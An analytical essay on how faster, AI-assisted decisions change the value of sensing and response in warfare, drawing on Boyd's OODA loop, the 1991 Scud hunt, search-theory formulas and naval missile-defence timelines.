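# How faster decisions change the value of sensing and response in AI-enabled security

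## Why speed is thought to give an advantage

Armed forces, and the people who defend computer networks, want artificial intelligence largely because it shortens the time between noticing something and acting on it. The belief that this time matters is much older than AI, and a case from the war in Ukraine shows where it comes from. In mid-2022 Russian artillery could generally put accurate fire on a target three to five minutes after a drone had spotted it. If the Russians had found the target by radar, by sound or by its radio emissions, about half an hour went by before the shells fell, and they fell inaccurately. The figures come from Ukrainian gun crews whom Watling and Reynolds debriefed for *Ukraine at War* (2022). Ukrainian artillery units also reported that they could consistently evade Russian fire, and it is easy to see how, since a howitzer can be a long way off after half an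 hour. The radar detection was correct, and by the time anyone acted on it it was nearly worthless. (Watling and Reynolds blame poor Russian reconnaissance as well as slow response, so delay was not the whole story.)

### The decision cycle and the kill chain

Most discussion of military speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea. Starting in the 1970s, Boyd described fighting as a sequence that each side repeats: observe, orient, decide, act. Soldiers call this the OODA loop, though a plainer name is the decision cycle.

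Suppose a Ukrainian drone pilot sees six guns in a field. Seeing them is the observation. Orienting means working out what they are, which is hard because Russian batteries have built dummy positions from one gun and several wrecks to draw fire. Then somebody decides whether to shoot, wait or save the ammunition. The shot is the action, and what the pilot sees afterwards, whether burning vehicles or a row of scrap, is the next observation.

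The kill chain is narrower. It covers the steps from finding one target to striking it and checking the result, which American airmen usually list as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, describe a small one. A Z-16 reconnaissance drone, which can stay up for four hours, searches for a Ukrainian gun (find) and pinpoints its position (fix). The Z-16 keeps the gun in view (track) while the Russians choose a weapon and clear its use (target). The weapon is a Lancet, a drone that explodes on its target and can fly for only 40 minutes. It dives (engage), and the Z-16's operator watches the result and orders another strike if the first failed (assess).

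Latency is the time between an observation and the action based on it. For a kill chain, it is the sum of the times its steps take, so speeding up one step helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total. If a strike takes 60 minutes and image analysis accounts for 10 of them, software that does the analysis instantly still leaves 50. The slow part is often administrative. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that when Russia tried to hit Ukrainian air defences with long-range missiles in 2022, target data went to the strategic command in Moscow, then to the military districts, and then into a 24-hour strike plan.

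### Latency, throughput and tempo

People who praise speed sometimes mean throughput, the number of decisions a force makes per hour, rather than latency, the time each decision takes. Throughput can rise while each decision takes as long as before, as a supermarket serves more customers by opening more tills. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, Bloomberg reported in *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but latency can't be worked out from this rate because planners may have picked some of those targets months earlier.

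The same caution applies to an often-repeated figure about the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system (software that analyses data and recommends options, leaving approval to a person). According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. CSET presents this as acceleration, but the comparison is of staff numbers and doesn't show how long the work took.

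Russia's long-range strike campaign suggests that the number of strikes can rise without faster planning. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that an average of 3.6 drone strikes followed each missile strike in a given area in 2024, and seven in 2026. Yet bursts of attacks were still four to eight days apart. They infer that Russian planners had not necessarily become quicker, and that each plan now included more strikes.

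Tempo is how fast one side goes through its decision cycle relative to the other. A force that cuts its latency from an hour to half an hour has still fallen behind if its opponent has gone from an hour to ten minutes. Relative tempo can also change without computers. Soviet crews needed as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud missile. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews had cut this to under half an hour, according to the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, and the coalition planners hunting them did not know it.

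### The argument for reading at machine speed

The case for handing perception to machines runs roughly as follows:

1. Sensors produce more data than people can read in time to use it.
2. While people read, the situation changes, so their conclusions describe a state of affairs that has passed.
3. The side that acts first sets the terms, and the other side has to respond to them.
4. AI shortens the reading.

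A force that gives the reading to AI will therefore act sooner and on fresher information, and will keep its opponent responding.

The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), an article on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes almost the same argument, that no team of analysts can keep up with the data and that AI cuts decision cycles from hours to seconds. The article also recommends secure cloud computing, and Microsoft, which sells it, supported the series. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran as head of US Central Command, made a similar claim in March 2026, when he said that AI let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", as DefenseScoop reported. He also said, in a statement that CSET quotes, that AI tools could reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. He was talking about his own war while it was going on, and he did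 not say which processes he meant or how long any particular decision had taken.

Two essays from the US National Defense University make the argument in more theoretical terms. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that events across land, sea, air, space and computer networks now move too fast for people to follow unaided, though she offers no measurement of this. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, focus on how a situation changes while a headquarters is still deciding. They are writing about the contest over beliefs and information, where conditions change constantly, but their point also applies well to targets that can move, such as howitzers. It hardly applies to fixed targets such as bridges.

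The US Department of War (2026) is also often cited here, because its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum contains the phrase "speed wins". In context, the phrase mostly refers to how quickly the department adopts AI. The department wants to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. But it also orders measurements of "operational cycle-time" for its main projects, one of which is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to executing the kill chain.

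The argument depends on reading being the slow part, which is only sometimes true. CSET looked at two other military processes, the resupply of ammunition to artillery and the planning of daily air missions, which still runs on a decades-old 72-hour timeline. CSET expects AI to speed up both, but the main obstacle it found was getting the data, much of which sits with individual units in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. In the Scud hunt of 1991, the bottleneck was identifying targets. Coalition pilots already circling overhead sighted mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could acquire the target well enough to release weapons on only eight, because a launcher looked much like a truck on their sensors. Software that recognises launchers might well have helped them, mainly by telling launchers from trucks and only secondarily by saving time.

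The claim that whoever acts first controls how the fight unfolds is even weaker. An artillery battery that fires first, but at wrecks, wastes its shells and reveals its position to the enemy. Defenders of the claim tend to cite Boyd, but his view of it is disputed.

### What Boyd meant

In his charts for the briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd advised pilots and armies to operate at a faster tempo than their adversaries or, "better yet", to get inside the adversary's loop. Slightly East of New (2010), a website about his ideas, reproduces the charts. He reasoned that an opponent who faces changes that come too fast cannot form a mental picture that fits them, and becomes confused. Richards (2018), in *Boyd's Real OODA Loop*, quotes a summary of the aim as changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend. This is a claim about the opponent's comprehension, which elapsed time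 measures poorly.

Over time, Boyd gave increasing weight to orientation. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* recounts that his followers still drew the loop as four words in a cycle in the late 1980s. Boyd's own sketch, from June 1995, appears in his briefing *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. It puts orientation at the centre, shaped by a person's heritage, culture and experience. Orientation in turn affects both what people notice and what they decide. An arrow runs directly from orientation to action, which allows for a practised crew that acts without a separate decision. The sketch is also closer than the four-word cycle to how a headquarters works, since scouts keep watching while the tanks move.

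On this view, the slower side can win. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes two hypothetical opponents, A and B. B runs through its decision loops faster, but A can follow how B understands the situation, while B has no such insight into A. A can therefore control the pace and shape of events, and B makes its quick decisions with a poor understanding of the situation. Speed still matters in this example, because B might recover the initiative if A fails to press its advantage.

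A blog post from INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, complains that people often reduce Boyd's work to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that this rule has misled discussion of military AI. People who talk of outpacing the enemy's loop assume that the enemy decides in the same way and from similar information. A side that rushes through its own loop may lose track of what its opponent is doing, when it would have done better to wait until acting would hurt the opponent most. Daniels also doubts that a model of two fighter pilots applies to a whole campaign, in which many people run interdependent loops of different lengths.

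Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, worries that if models trained on past data handle orientation, the interpretation step, they may produce an answer sooner and still fail when the enemy does something new or feeds them false information. Speed also does not correct the beliefs that guide what armed forces look for. An expert whom Raska interviewed described a circle that exists even without AI, in which armed forces aim their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already believe they need to know.

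Boyd is partly to blame for the view that decision-making is a race, since his charts do include advice to be faster. But he valued speed for its effect on the opponent's understanding. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect an advantage for a force that has only sped up its internal processes, and even less for one that misunderstands the enemy.

### People in the loop, and the other use of saved time

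How much time AI can save depends partly on the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, which adds their thinking time to its latency. With a human on the loop, the machine need not wait and acts unless a person stops it. A weapon supervised this way will therefore fire if the person is busy, asleep or unsure, whereas one that needs approval will not. Annett associates approval in the loop with legal clarity and control over escalation, and supervision on the loop with tempo. She adds a human "near" the loop, who influences the goals and thresholds under which the machine works.

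American commanders say they practice the stricter form of human oversight. "Humans are always in the loop," Cooper said in April 2026, according to the Lokmat Times (2026). His statement does not show whether human approval remains a real check when software proposes hundreds of targets.

A commander who spends less time reading reports can use the time saved to act sooner or to think longer. Suppose a decision can affect the outcome only if it is carried out within 30 minutes. Reading the reports takes 20 minutes and carrying out the order takes 5, which leaves 5 for thought. If software cuts the reading to 2 minutes, the commander can still think for 5 minutes and finish at minute 12, or think for 23 minutes and finish at minute 30. The longer deliberation leaves time to consider whether the guns in the field are wrecks. These numbers are invented, but the choice is real, and the slogan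 about shorter loops obscures it.

Murray and colleagues caution that a deliberately slow process may still be running when the window for action closes. This risk depends largely on whether decision-makers know how long the window is. A ship's crew can estimate when an incoming missile will arrive and use the minutes before the last safe moment to think. An artillery officer targeting a howitzer does not know when its crew will drive away, so each further minute of thought makes it more likely that the howitzer will be gone when the shells land.

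## How delay reduces the value of a detection

An artillery officer who delays while a howitzer may be driving away would want to know how much each minute reduces the chance of hitting it. Naval escorts faced the same problem in the Second World War. When a submarine torpedoed a ship in a convoy, the burning ship marked where the submarine had just been, and the escorts had to find the submarine before it got far. These searches are called flaming datum problems, and *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) traces the mathematics back to that war.

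Firing a missile similarly reveals the launcher's position, because anyone who tracks the missile can extrapolate its path back to the launch site. After the 1991 Gulf War, *TBMs and the Flaming Datum Problem* (Washburn, 1993) adapted the submarine hunters' method to Iraq's Scuds.

### Searching a growing circle

Suppose a launcher drives off at speed U as soon as it has fired. After s hours it may be anywhere in a circle of radius Us, which has an area of π(Us)². An aircraft searches for it at speed V with a sensor that finds launchers within a strip of width W, so it covers VW square miles per hour. The searched area grows in proportion to time, while the circle's area grows with the square of time.

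At any moment the aircraft is covering the circle at a rate of VW/(πU²s²) per hour, and Washburn treats this fraction as the rate of detection. The time late, t, is the time between the launch and the aircraft's arrival. Adding up the rate from t onwards gives the expected number of detections:

n = VW / (πU²t)

The actual number depends on luck. If detections occur independently and at random, the chance of having none is exp(−n), so the chance of at least one is

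P = 1 − exp(−VW / (πU²t))

This formula sets no limit on how long the aircraft can search, but P still stays below 1 because the circle grows faster than the aircraft can search it. Staying longer also does little to make up for arriving late. An aircraft that arrives an hour after the launch gets half of its expected detections in its first hour of searching, and the other half are spread over all the time after that.

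Washburn's figures for a Scud hunt are a search speed of 100 mph, a strip 10 miles wide and a launcher that flees at 20 mph. They give the following results:

| Time late | Circle on arrival (square miles) | Chance of detection | Chance with double the search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5,027 | 33% | 55% |
| 1 hour | 1,257 | 55% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 314 | 80% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 35 | 99% | over 99.9% |

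Washburn chose the width of the strip arbitrarily, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The shape of the curve has some experimental support. Military officers played the launcher and the searcher in 295 runs of an abstract version of the game, and the times at which the searcher succeeded agreed with the theory.

### When speed makes a sensor more valuable

The search rate and the delay enter the formula only as the ratio VW/t, so halving the delay raises the chance of detection as much as doubling the search rate. An air force that arrives after an hour can raise its chance of detection from 55% to 80% either by doubling its sensor's sweep width or by arriving after half an hour. The target's speed matters more because it is squared. If the launcher drove twice as fast, the aircraft would have to arrive in a quarter of the time to have the same chance of finding it.

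A faster response can make a better sensor more or less worth buying, depending on how good the force already is. With Washburn's numbers, doubling the search rate raises the chance of finding the launcher by 15 percentage points at a time late of four hours, 22 points at two hours and 25 points at one hour. Over this range, speed and sensing reinforce each other. The gain falls to 16 points at 30 minutes and to less than one point at 10 minutes, when the aircraft would nearly always find the launcher even without the better sensor.

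For small improvements, faster response and extra search rate change from complements to substitutes when the expected number of detections, n, reaches one. If r = 1/t is the speed of response, the effect of r on the value of extra search rate is proportional to (1 − n)exp(−n), which is positive when n is below one and negative when it is above. In the Scud example, n is one at a time late of about 48 minutes, when the chance of detection is 63%. A force slower than that has reason to improve its sensors and response together, while a faster force can treat them as substitutes and buy whichever is cheaper.

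The formula also shows that the benefit of arriving a minute earlier depends on the delay. At two hours, it raises the chance of detection by about a fifth of a percentage point. At 24 minutes, it adds just over one point, the largest gain in this example. At five minutes, it adds practically nothing.

Delay also increases the number of weapons needed to find a moving target. In *Time-Critical Targeting*, a thesis by a US Air Force major, Marzolf (2004) considered a small missile, then in development, that could search about 25 square miles for a vehicle and was expected to cost $33,000. If a launcher flees at 35 mph and the missiles arrive after 10 minutes, five can cover the circle it could have reached. After 20 minutes it takes 17 missiles, and after 30 minutes 39, so arriving after 30 minutes instead of 10 raises the cost from $165,000 to nearly $1.3 million. Marzolf points out that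 even these figures are too low, because the circle keeps growing while the missiles search.

### Fifteen minutes in a fleet of four aircraft

So far the time late has been a given, but in practice it depends on how far away the nearest aircraft is. Washburn worked an example with four aircraft, each on patrol a tenth of the time, over 100,000 square miles. When a launch occurs, the nearest one flies to the site at 300 mph. The average response time is 50 minutes, and 65% of launches end in a detection.

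He then supposed that some other system detects the launch and that the message takes 15 minutes to reach the aircraft. Detection falls seven points, to 58%. The loss is modest because the response was already slow.

More aircraft would shorten the flight to the launch site, but the average distance to the nearest one shrinks only with the square root of their number. Halving the response time to 25 minutes would therefore take 16 aircraft. By Washburn's formula, that would raise the chance of detection to about 85%.

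### How other information goes out of date

The area of the circle grows as the square of time only if the target can keep up its speed. A diesel submarine can't keep up a high speed for long, because under water it runs on a battery and the power it needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Hohzaki and Washburn's typical submarine can do 15 knots for 2.28 hours before its battery is flat. To get farther on the same charge, it has to go slower from the start. The area it may be in therefore grows more slowly after the first couple of hours, and a searcher who is already late loses less from further delay.

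*Information Latency* (Subedi and Shrestha, 2026), a paper on lending, insurance and other economic decisions, proves a more general result. It considers a quantity that changes partly at random and a decision-maker who last saw it accurately a time τ ago. It measures uncertainty by the variance, the average squared error of the best possible forecast. For short delays, the variance is approximately σ²τ, where σ² measures how strongly the quantity fluctuates. Uncertainty therefore grows in proportion to the delay at first, even when the observation was perfect and the decision-maker knows exactly how the quantity tends to behave.

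How the variance grows after that depends on whether the quantity tends to return to normal. If it wanders freely, the variance keeps growing without limit. If something pulls it back at a rate κ, the variance is (σ²/2κ)(1 − exp(−2κτ)), which levels off at σ²/2κ. A patrol boat that never strays far from its harbour is an example of the second case. A sighting from ten minutes ago is a good guide to where the boat is, but one from yesterday or last week shows little more than that the boat belongs to the harbour. Shortening a delay from a week to a day would therefore gain almost nothing. Delay does more harm when the target is a fleeing launcher than when it is this boat or a random wanderer, because the launcher is leaving on purpose.

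Uncertainty usually grows as a detection ages, but after a rare observation it can rise and then fall. Suppose that an air-defence radar is on 90% of the time, that its silences end at random after an hour on average, and that a drone has just found it silent. For the next few minutes the radar is probably still off. After about 44 minutes it is as likely to be on as off, and uncertainty is at its highest. By the next day the radar is 90% likely to be on, so there is less uncertainty than there was at 44 minutes. Subedi and Shrestha stress that this doesn't make old information better. Averaged over everything a sensor might report, fresher information never leaves more uncertainty than older information.

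They also find that sensors that report at regular intervals provide fresher information than sensors that report irregularly at the same average rate. If updates come exactly every 30 days, the latest one is on average 15 days old when somebody needs it. If they come at random, once every 30 days on average, its average age is 30 days, because a decision is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. A drone's or satellite's average revisit time therefore doesn't fully determine how old its pictures will be when they are needed.

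### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired 88 Scuds at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain during the Gulf War. They did little military damage, but the United States feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab members would then leave the coalition. It therefore put a great deal of effort into hunting the Scuds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) gives 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, and Marzolf gives more than 4,700.

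The coalition's aircraft circled over areas in western and southern Iraq, hoping to catch launchers after they had fired and before they could hide. The Pentagon estimated that a launcher could be five miles from its launch site within ten minutes, which meant 78 square miles to search. British and American special forces also looked for launchers on the ground. When a British team found one, its message went to the air headquarters in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and then to the strike aircraft. According to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, at least 50 minutes passed between when the team identified a target and when the bombs arrived, about as long as the same procedure had taken over the Ho Chi Minh Trail two decades earlier. At 30 mph, the speed implied by the Pentagon's estimate, a launcher that drove off when the team first saw it could have been anywhere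 in an area of nearly 2,000 square miles by the time the bombs arrived.

After the war, United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. Many wrecks the coalition had counted as launchers were fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

Coalition aircraft sometimes reached the general area only a few minutes after a launch, but the crews had already driven to hiding places chosen in advance, according to James Wirtz, whom the same RAND study quotes. With a time late of five minutes, Washburn's formula makes detection practically certain. It fails here because it assumes that there is nowhere to hide. Washburn says the method applies to a crew that is trying to get lost in open country, not to one that is hurrying back to a shelter.

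When a target can reach shelter, a faster response helps only if it arrives before the target is under cover. Suppose a launcher that can drive at 20 mph is two miles from a culvert where it can hide, so it is exposed for six minutes. An air force that cuts its response time from an hour to ten minutes gains nothing against this launcher, but one that cuts it from ten minutes to three gains a great deal. In open country, the value of arriving sooner rises smoothly instead.

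The formula also leaves out whether the searcher recognises what the sensor has found. In Iraq the pilots usually failed to recognise a launcher even when it was in sight. But the formula overstates the difficulty for a searcher who can guess where the target has gone. A sergeant in the British special forces said that a launch was visible from 30 miles away, and that he could generally work out where the launcher would be by studying the layout of the roads. A searcher who knows which road the launcher took needs to search a strip, whose area grows only in proportion to time.

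### Single-digit minutes

The US Air Force responded to the failure by trying to get faster. Around 2000, General John Jumper, who later became its chief of staff, set a goal for destroying targets that had just appeared: "I would challenge us to do it in single-digit minutes." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) describes the effort that followed. The goal was not precisely defined. In *From Sensor to Shooter*, from the same magazine, the ten minutes end when an aircraft locks on to the target, so they exclude the weapon's flight.

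Some of the measured gains were large. Major General Daniel Leaf took part in two training flights with similar scenarios. On one, a controller directed British Harrier pilots to the target by radio, using landmarks such as a bridge or a building, and they needed about 10 minutes to find it. On the other, American F-16 pilots received the target's location and description over a data link, and had it in view and attacked in less than a minute. The comparison involves only two flights, comes from an officer who was arguing for data links, and covers one step of the kill chain. Getting a target approved took an average of 14 days in the Kosovo war of 1999, where more than a dozen nations had a say.

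Leaf acknowledged that physics limits what faster communication can achieve. If an aircraft is 20 minutes away, he said, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. At about the same time, the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, judged that much more was needed to cut strike times significantly (GAO, 2001).

One way to reduce the travel delay was to put the weapon where the sensor already was. The Air Force armed its Predator drones with Hellfire missiles, and by 2003 its operators could match a Predator's picture to map coordinates in under a minute. The Predator was slow, and Marzolf notes that it needed more than an hour to fly 100 miles at its cruising speed of 70 to 90 knots. But it could stay overhead and keep the target in view, which left no area of uncertainty to search. Washburn's model describes a searcher who has to find a lost target again, so it applies to continuous tracking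 only when the track is lost, and it implies that even half an hour's loss makes the target much harder to find.

Others wanted faster weapons. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, proposed a missile that would fly towards a launch site at eight times the speed of sound while a radar satellite followed the launcher and sent corrections. They were planning for a war with China, where long-range missiles could hide in a vast area among millions of civilian vehicles. The satellite matters at least as much as the missile, because without it, a missile that arrives in ten minutes must still search everywhere the launcher could have driven in that time.

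The Defense Science Board's *Time Critical Conventional Strike from Strategic Standoff* (2009) argued against relying on speed. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined five scenarios that it had expected to require very rapid long-range strikes, including a terrorist meeting and a shipment of nuclear material. None required a weapon that could reach anywhere in the world within an hour. Planning and deciding could take far longer than the weapon's flight, and the United States could almost always do something else to gain time. The board preferred better tracking and weapons that could loiter unseen near the target. It assumed from the outset that good intelligence was available, which is a large assumption for mobile launchers.

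### How opponents adapt

All the calculations so far assume that the target's behaviour stays the same, but targets with crews adapt. Before the bombing began, Iraq had already cut the time its crews needed to prepare a launch, built holding pens beside the highways and set out high-quality decoys, some of them from East Germany. The fixed launch sites that the coalition bombed on the first night were also decoys, and the mobile launchers had already dispersed.

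Later opponents learned from Iraq. In 1999, Serb forces hid their tanks under trees and operated in small groups that mixed with civilians. Airborne radar could detect a moving vehicle but could not distinguish a tank from a tractor pulling refugees. NATO aircraft generally had to stay above 15,000 feet for their own safety, and from that height some F-16 pilots mistook a column of refugees for a military one and bombed it. A quicker strike would only have hit the refugees sooner. NATO afterwards let its pilots descend to 5,000 feet, accepting more danger to them so that they could identify targets better.

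By 2023 it had become normal for targets to hide and move. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Moving Target Engagement ASC23 Transcript* (2023), a US Air Force officer said that moving targets had been the exception when the officer joined a first squadron as a lieutenant, but were now the rule. One reason, the officer said, was that competitors had watched American precision strikes in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan.

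Crews can also launch together and overwhelm the aircraft hunting them. Four aircraft can't respond to ten simultaneous launches, however quickly they are alerted. Washburn assumed that launches are far enough apart for the nearest aircraft always to be free, but he thought this was one of the weaker parts of his model because crews have a strong reason to launch together.

These replies limit what the side making them can do, which is the best argument for faster strikes even when the strikes hit nothing. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), who use game theory to study such attacks, point out that paralysing an enemy, so that it decides not to launch missiles or move vehicles, is worthwhile in itself. The Pentagon defended the Scud hunt on similar grounds. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also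 thought the hunt had probably made it harder for Iraq to fire several missiles at once.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline the hunt caused. After the first week, Iraq fired about as often from the south as from the west, although special forces operated only in the west, so the ground teams can hardly have been the main reason. Aircraft patrolled both areas, so this comparison can't show whether they contributed. But launches increased again in the last week of the war, while the hunt continued, which suggests that the crews had learned to work around it.

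## How warning time becomes chances to respond

Delay hurts a hunter because the search area keeps growing. The crew of a ship under missile attack don't have to search for the missile once they have detected it, because it is coming to them, but they have only until it arrives to decide what to do.

### The defender's time budget

If a missile appears at a range D and approaches at a speed v, it arrives after D/v seconds. In that time the defending crew have to identify it, decide to fire and wait for an interceptor to fly out. A missile that appears 30 km away and flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, arrives in 100 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 33 seconds.

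For missiles that skim the waves, D depends mainly on the curvature of the earth. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, gives the radar horizon in kilometres as

D = 4.124 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the ship's antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna 17 metres up can detect a missile flying at 10 metres when it is about 30 km away. Smith lists 19 anti-ship missiles. By those figures, the time from crossing the horizon to hitting the ship ranges from 24 seconds for a version of the Russian Sunburn, which flies at three times the speed of sound and three metres above the sea, to three and a half minutes for the Chinese Silkworm, which is slow and flies at 100 metres. Slow sea-skimmers such as the Exocet and the Harpoon take 80 to 90 seconds.

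A crew with enough time can fire an interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire again if it missed. Navies call this shoot-look-shoot, and each round of it is an engagement opportunity: one chance to fire at an incoming threat and see the result before it arrives. If there are n opportunities and each shot has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of stopping the missile is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every shot misses.

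Finding n requires tracking the positions of both the threat and the interceptor. If the crew take d seconds to identify the threat and decide, it is at range R = D − vd when they launch. An interceptor with speed u then meets it at range Ru/(u + v). If the interceptor misses and the crew take a seconds to confirm the miss, the threat travels another va metres past the meeting point before the next launch. The crew can keep launching until the next meeting point would fall inside the interceptor's minimum range.

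### A ship with 30 km of warning

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship. The radar horizon is 30 km. Interceptors fly at 1,000 metres per second and cannot hit anything closer than 2 km. Each shot has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the crew need five seconds to assess it.

| Missile speed | Time to decide | Where interceptors meet it (km from ship) | Shots | Chance of stopping it |
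|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 10 seconds | 20.8, 14.8, 10.2, 6.7, 4.0 | 5 | 97% |
| 300 m/s | 60 seconds | 9.2, 5.9, 3.4 | 3 | 88% |
| 900 m/s | 10 seconds | 11.1, 3.4 | 2 | 75% |
| 900 m/s | 30 seconds | none | 0 | 0% |

In the last case, the missile is only 3 km away when the crew decide, and an interceptor would meet it at 1.6 km, which is too close.

Cutting a crew's decision time from 60 seconds to 10 raises its chance of success against the slower missile by nine percentage points. Against the faster missile, cutting it from 30 seconds to 10 raises the chance by 75 points. Saving time therefore helps most when the defender has little left, but it raises the chance of success only when it allows another shot. Against the slower missile, the crew gets five shots whether it decides in 10 seconds or 35, so it could use those 25 seconds to make sure that the target is not an airliner.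 Deciding in nine seconds would allow a sixth shot but raise the chance of success by less than two points.

The formula for P assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, points out that an error common to all the shots, such as a mistake about the target's position, breaks this assumption. Suppose the ship's radar gives a false position one time in ten, sending every interceptor to the wrong place. No number of shots can then raise the chance of stopping the missile above 90%, and a crew would do better to use some of its time to check the radar than to fire again.

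Smith's own worked example is more favourable to the defender. A missile flies at 700 km per hour, or just under 200 metres per second, towards a ship armed with long-range interceptors, short-range interceptors and a gun, with ten seconds between shots. The ship gets nine shots. But the first two interceptors meet the missile 78 and 62 km away, beyond the example's 50 km radar horizon, so a ship that relied on its own radar could not have fired them.

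Some real missiles leave far less time to respond. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), a study for the US Navy, shoot-look-shoot was possible only against a limited range of threats. The designers of some missiles had aimed to combine speed, height and a small radar reflection so that a ship could launch only once. A ship might not be able to launch at all against a very fast, low missile coming from the direction of land, where the background clutters the radar picture. The council wanted better radars and a new short-range interceptor, the Evolved Sea Sparrow. Nine years later, Smith lists that interceptor among the weapons of American destroyers.

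A crew with few opportunities can fire several interceptors at each one. With two opportunities and two interceptors at each, the chance of stopping the missile in the example is 94%, nearly as good as with five single shots. But firing in pairs uses two and a half interceptors on average, while a crew with five opportunities uses about two, because it can stop when one hits. A crew that fired all five at once because it had no time to check for a hit would always use five. Saving interceptors matters in a long campaign. The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in the Red Sea between October 2023 and its return home in May 2024. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reported that its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said the ship did not have "an endless pew-pew-pew magazine". The crew worked out that they could use their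 five-inch gun against the more predictable targets.

### Seeing earlier instead of deciding faster

The number of shots depends on the detection range D and the decision time d only through D − vd, the missile's range at the first launch. Each extra second of decision time therefore has the same effect as losing v metres of detection range. Against the 900 m/s missile, the crew that need 30 seconds would get the same two shots as the crew that need 10 if they could detect it 18 km farther out, at 48 km.

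Earlier detection can add more shots than faster decisions can. With a 30 km horizon, even a crew that decided instantly would get only two shots at this missile, because a third requires the first launch to happen when the missile is at least 38.5 km away. Earlier detection can keep adding shots, at least until the missile is detected beyond the interceptor's reach. With detection at 48 km, the crew that decides in 10 seconds gets three shots. A navy that already decides quickly should therefore improve its sensors next.

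A taller mast helps only a little. By Smith's formula, doubling the antenna's height from 17 to 34 metres extends the horizon to 37 km, which adds eight seconds of warning against the fast missile. An aircraft at 6,000 metres has a horizon of more than 300 km. The National Research Council's *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) describes a supersonic missile launched 50 miles from a ship, whose radar can first detect it at about 12 nautical miles (22 km), leaving the crew only seconds to respond. If a radar aircraft shares its data over a network, the crew can launch an interceptor before their own radar detects the missile. The council also expected clearer data to shorten the decision, because commanders will not take responsibility for firing until the information is good enough.

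However, the aircraft has to stay in the air, and the ship has to be able to guide an interceptor towards a target its own radar cannot detect. In 2006 the US Navy had only one system that let a ship fire at a target using another unit's sensor data. Faster decisions may be appealing partly because they don't require an aircraft.

On 30 January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthis came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the crew destroyed it with Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. Military Times could not establish why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that it might have been a sea-skimmer, which flies so low that a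 ship may not detect it until it is well inside the range of those weapons. He also thought the crew might have fired other weapons and missed.

### Why the last line of defence came first

The Phalanx gun has a range of about 1.5 km, according to Smith. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in five seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second crosses it in less than two. If a sailor had to approve each burst, the gun would be nearly useless against the slower missile and useless against the faster one.

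After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies worried that their defences reacted too slowly to such weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, traces modern close-in weapons to this worry. The Soviet AK-630M entered service in 1979 and Phalanx in 1980, and both can fire without waiting for a person. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and then the fear of Soviet bombers, had led the United States to automate air defence earlier. From the late 1950s, the SAGE network turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach each aircraft. People still ordered the attack, and they had time to do so against bombers.

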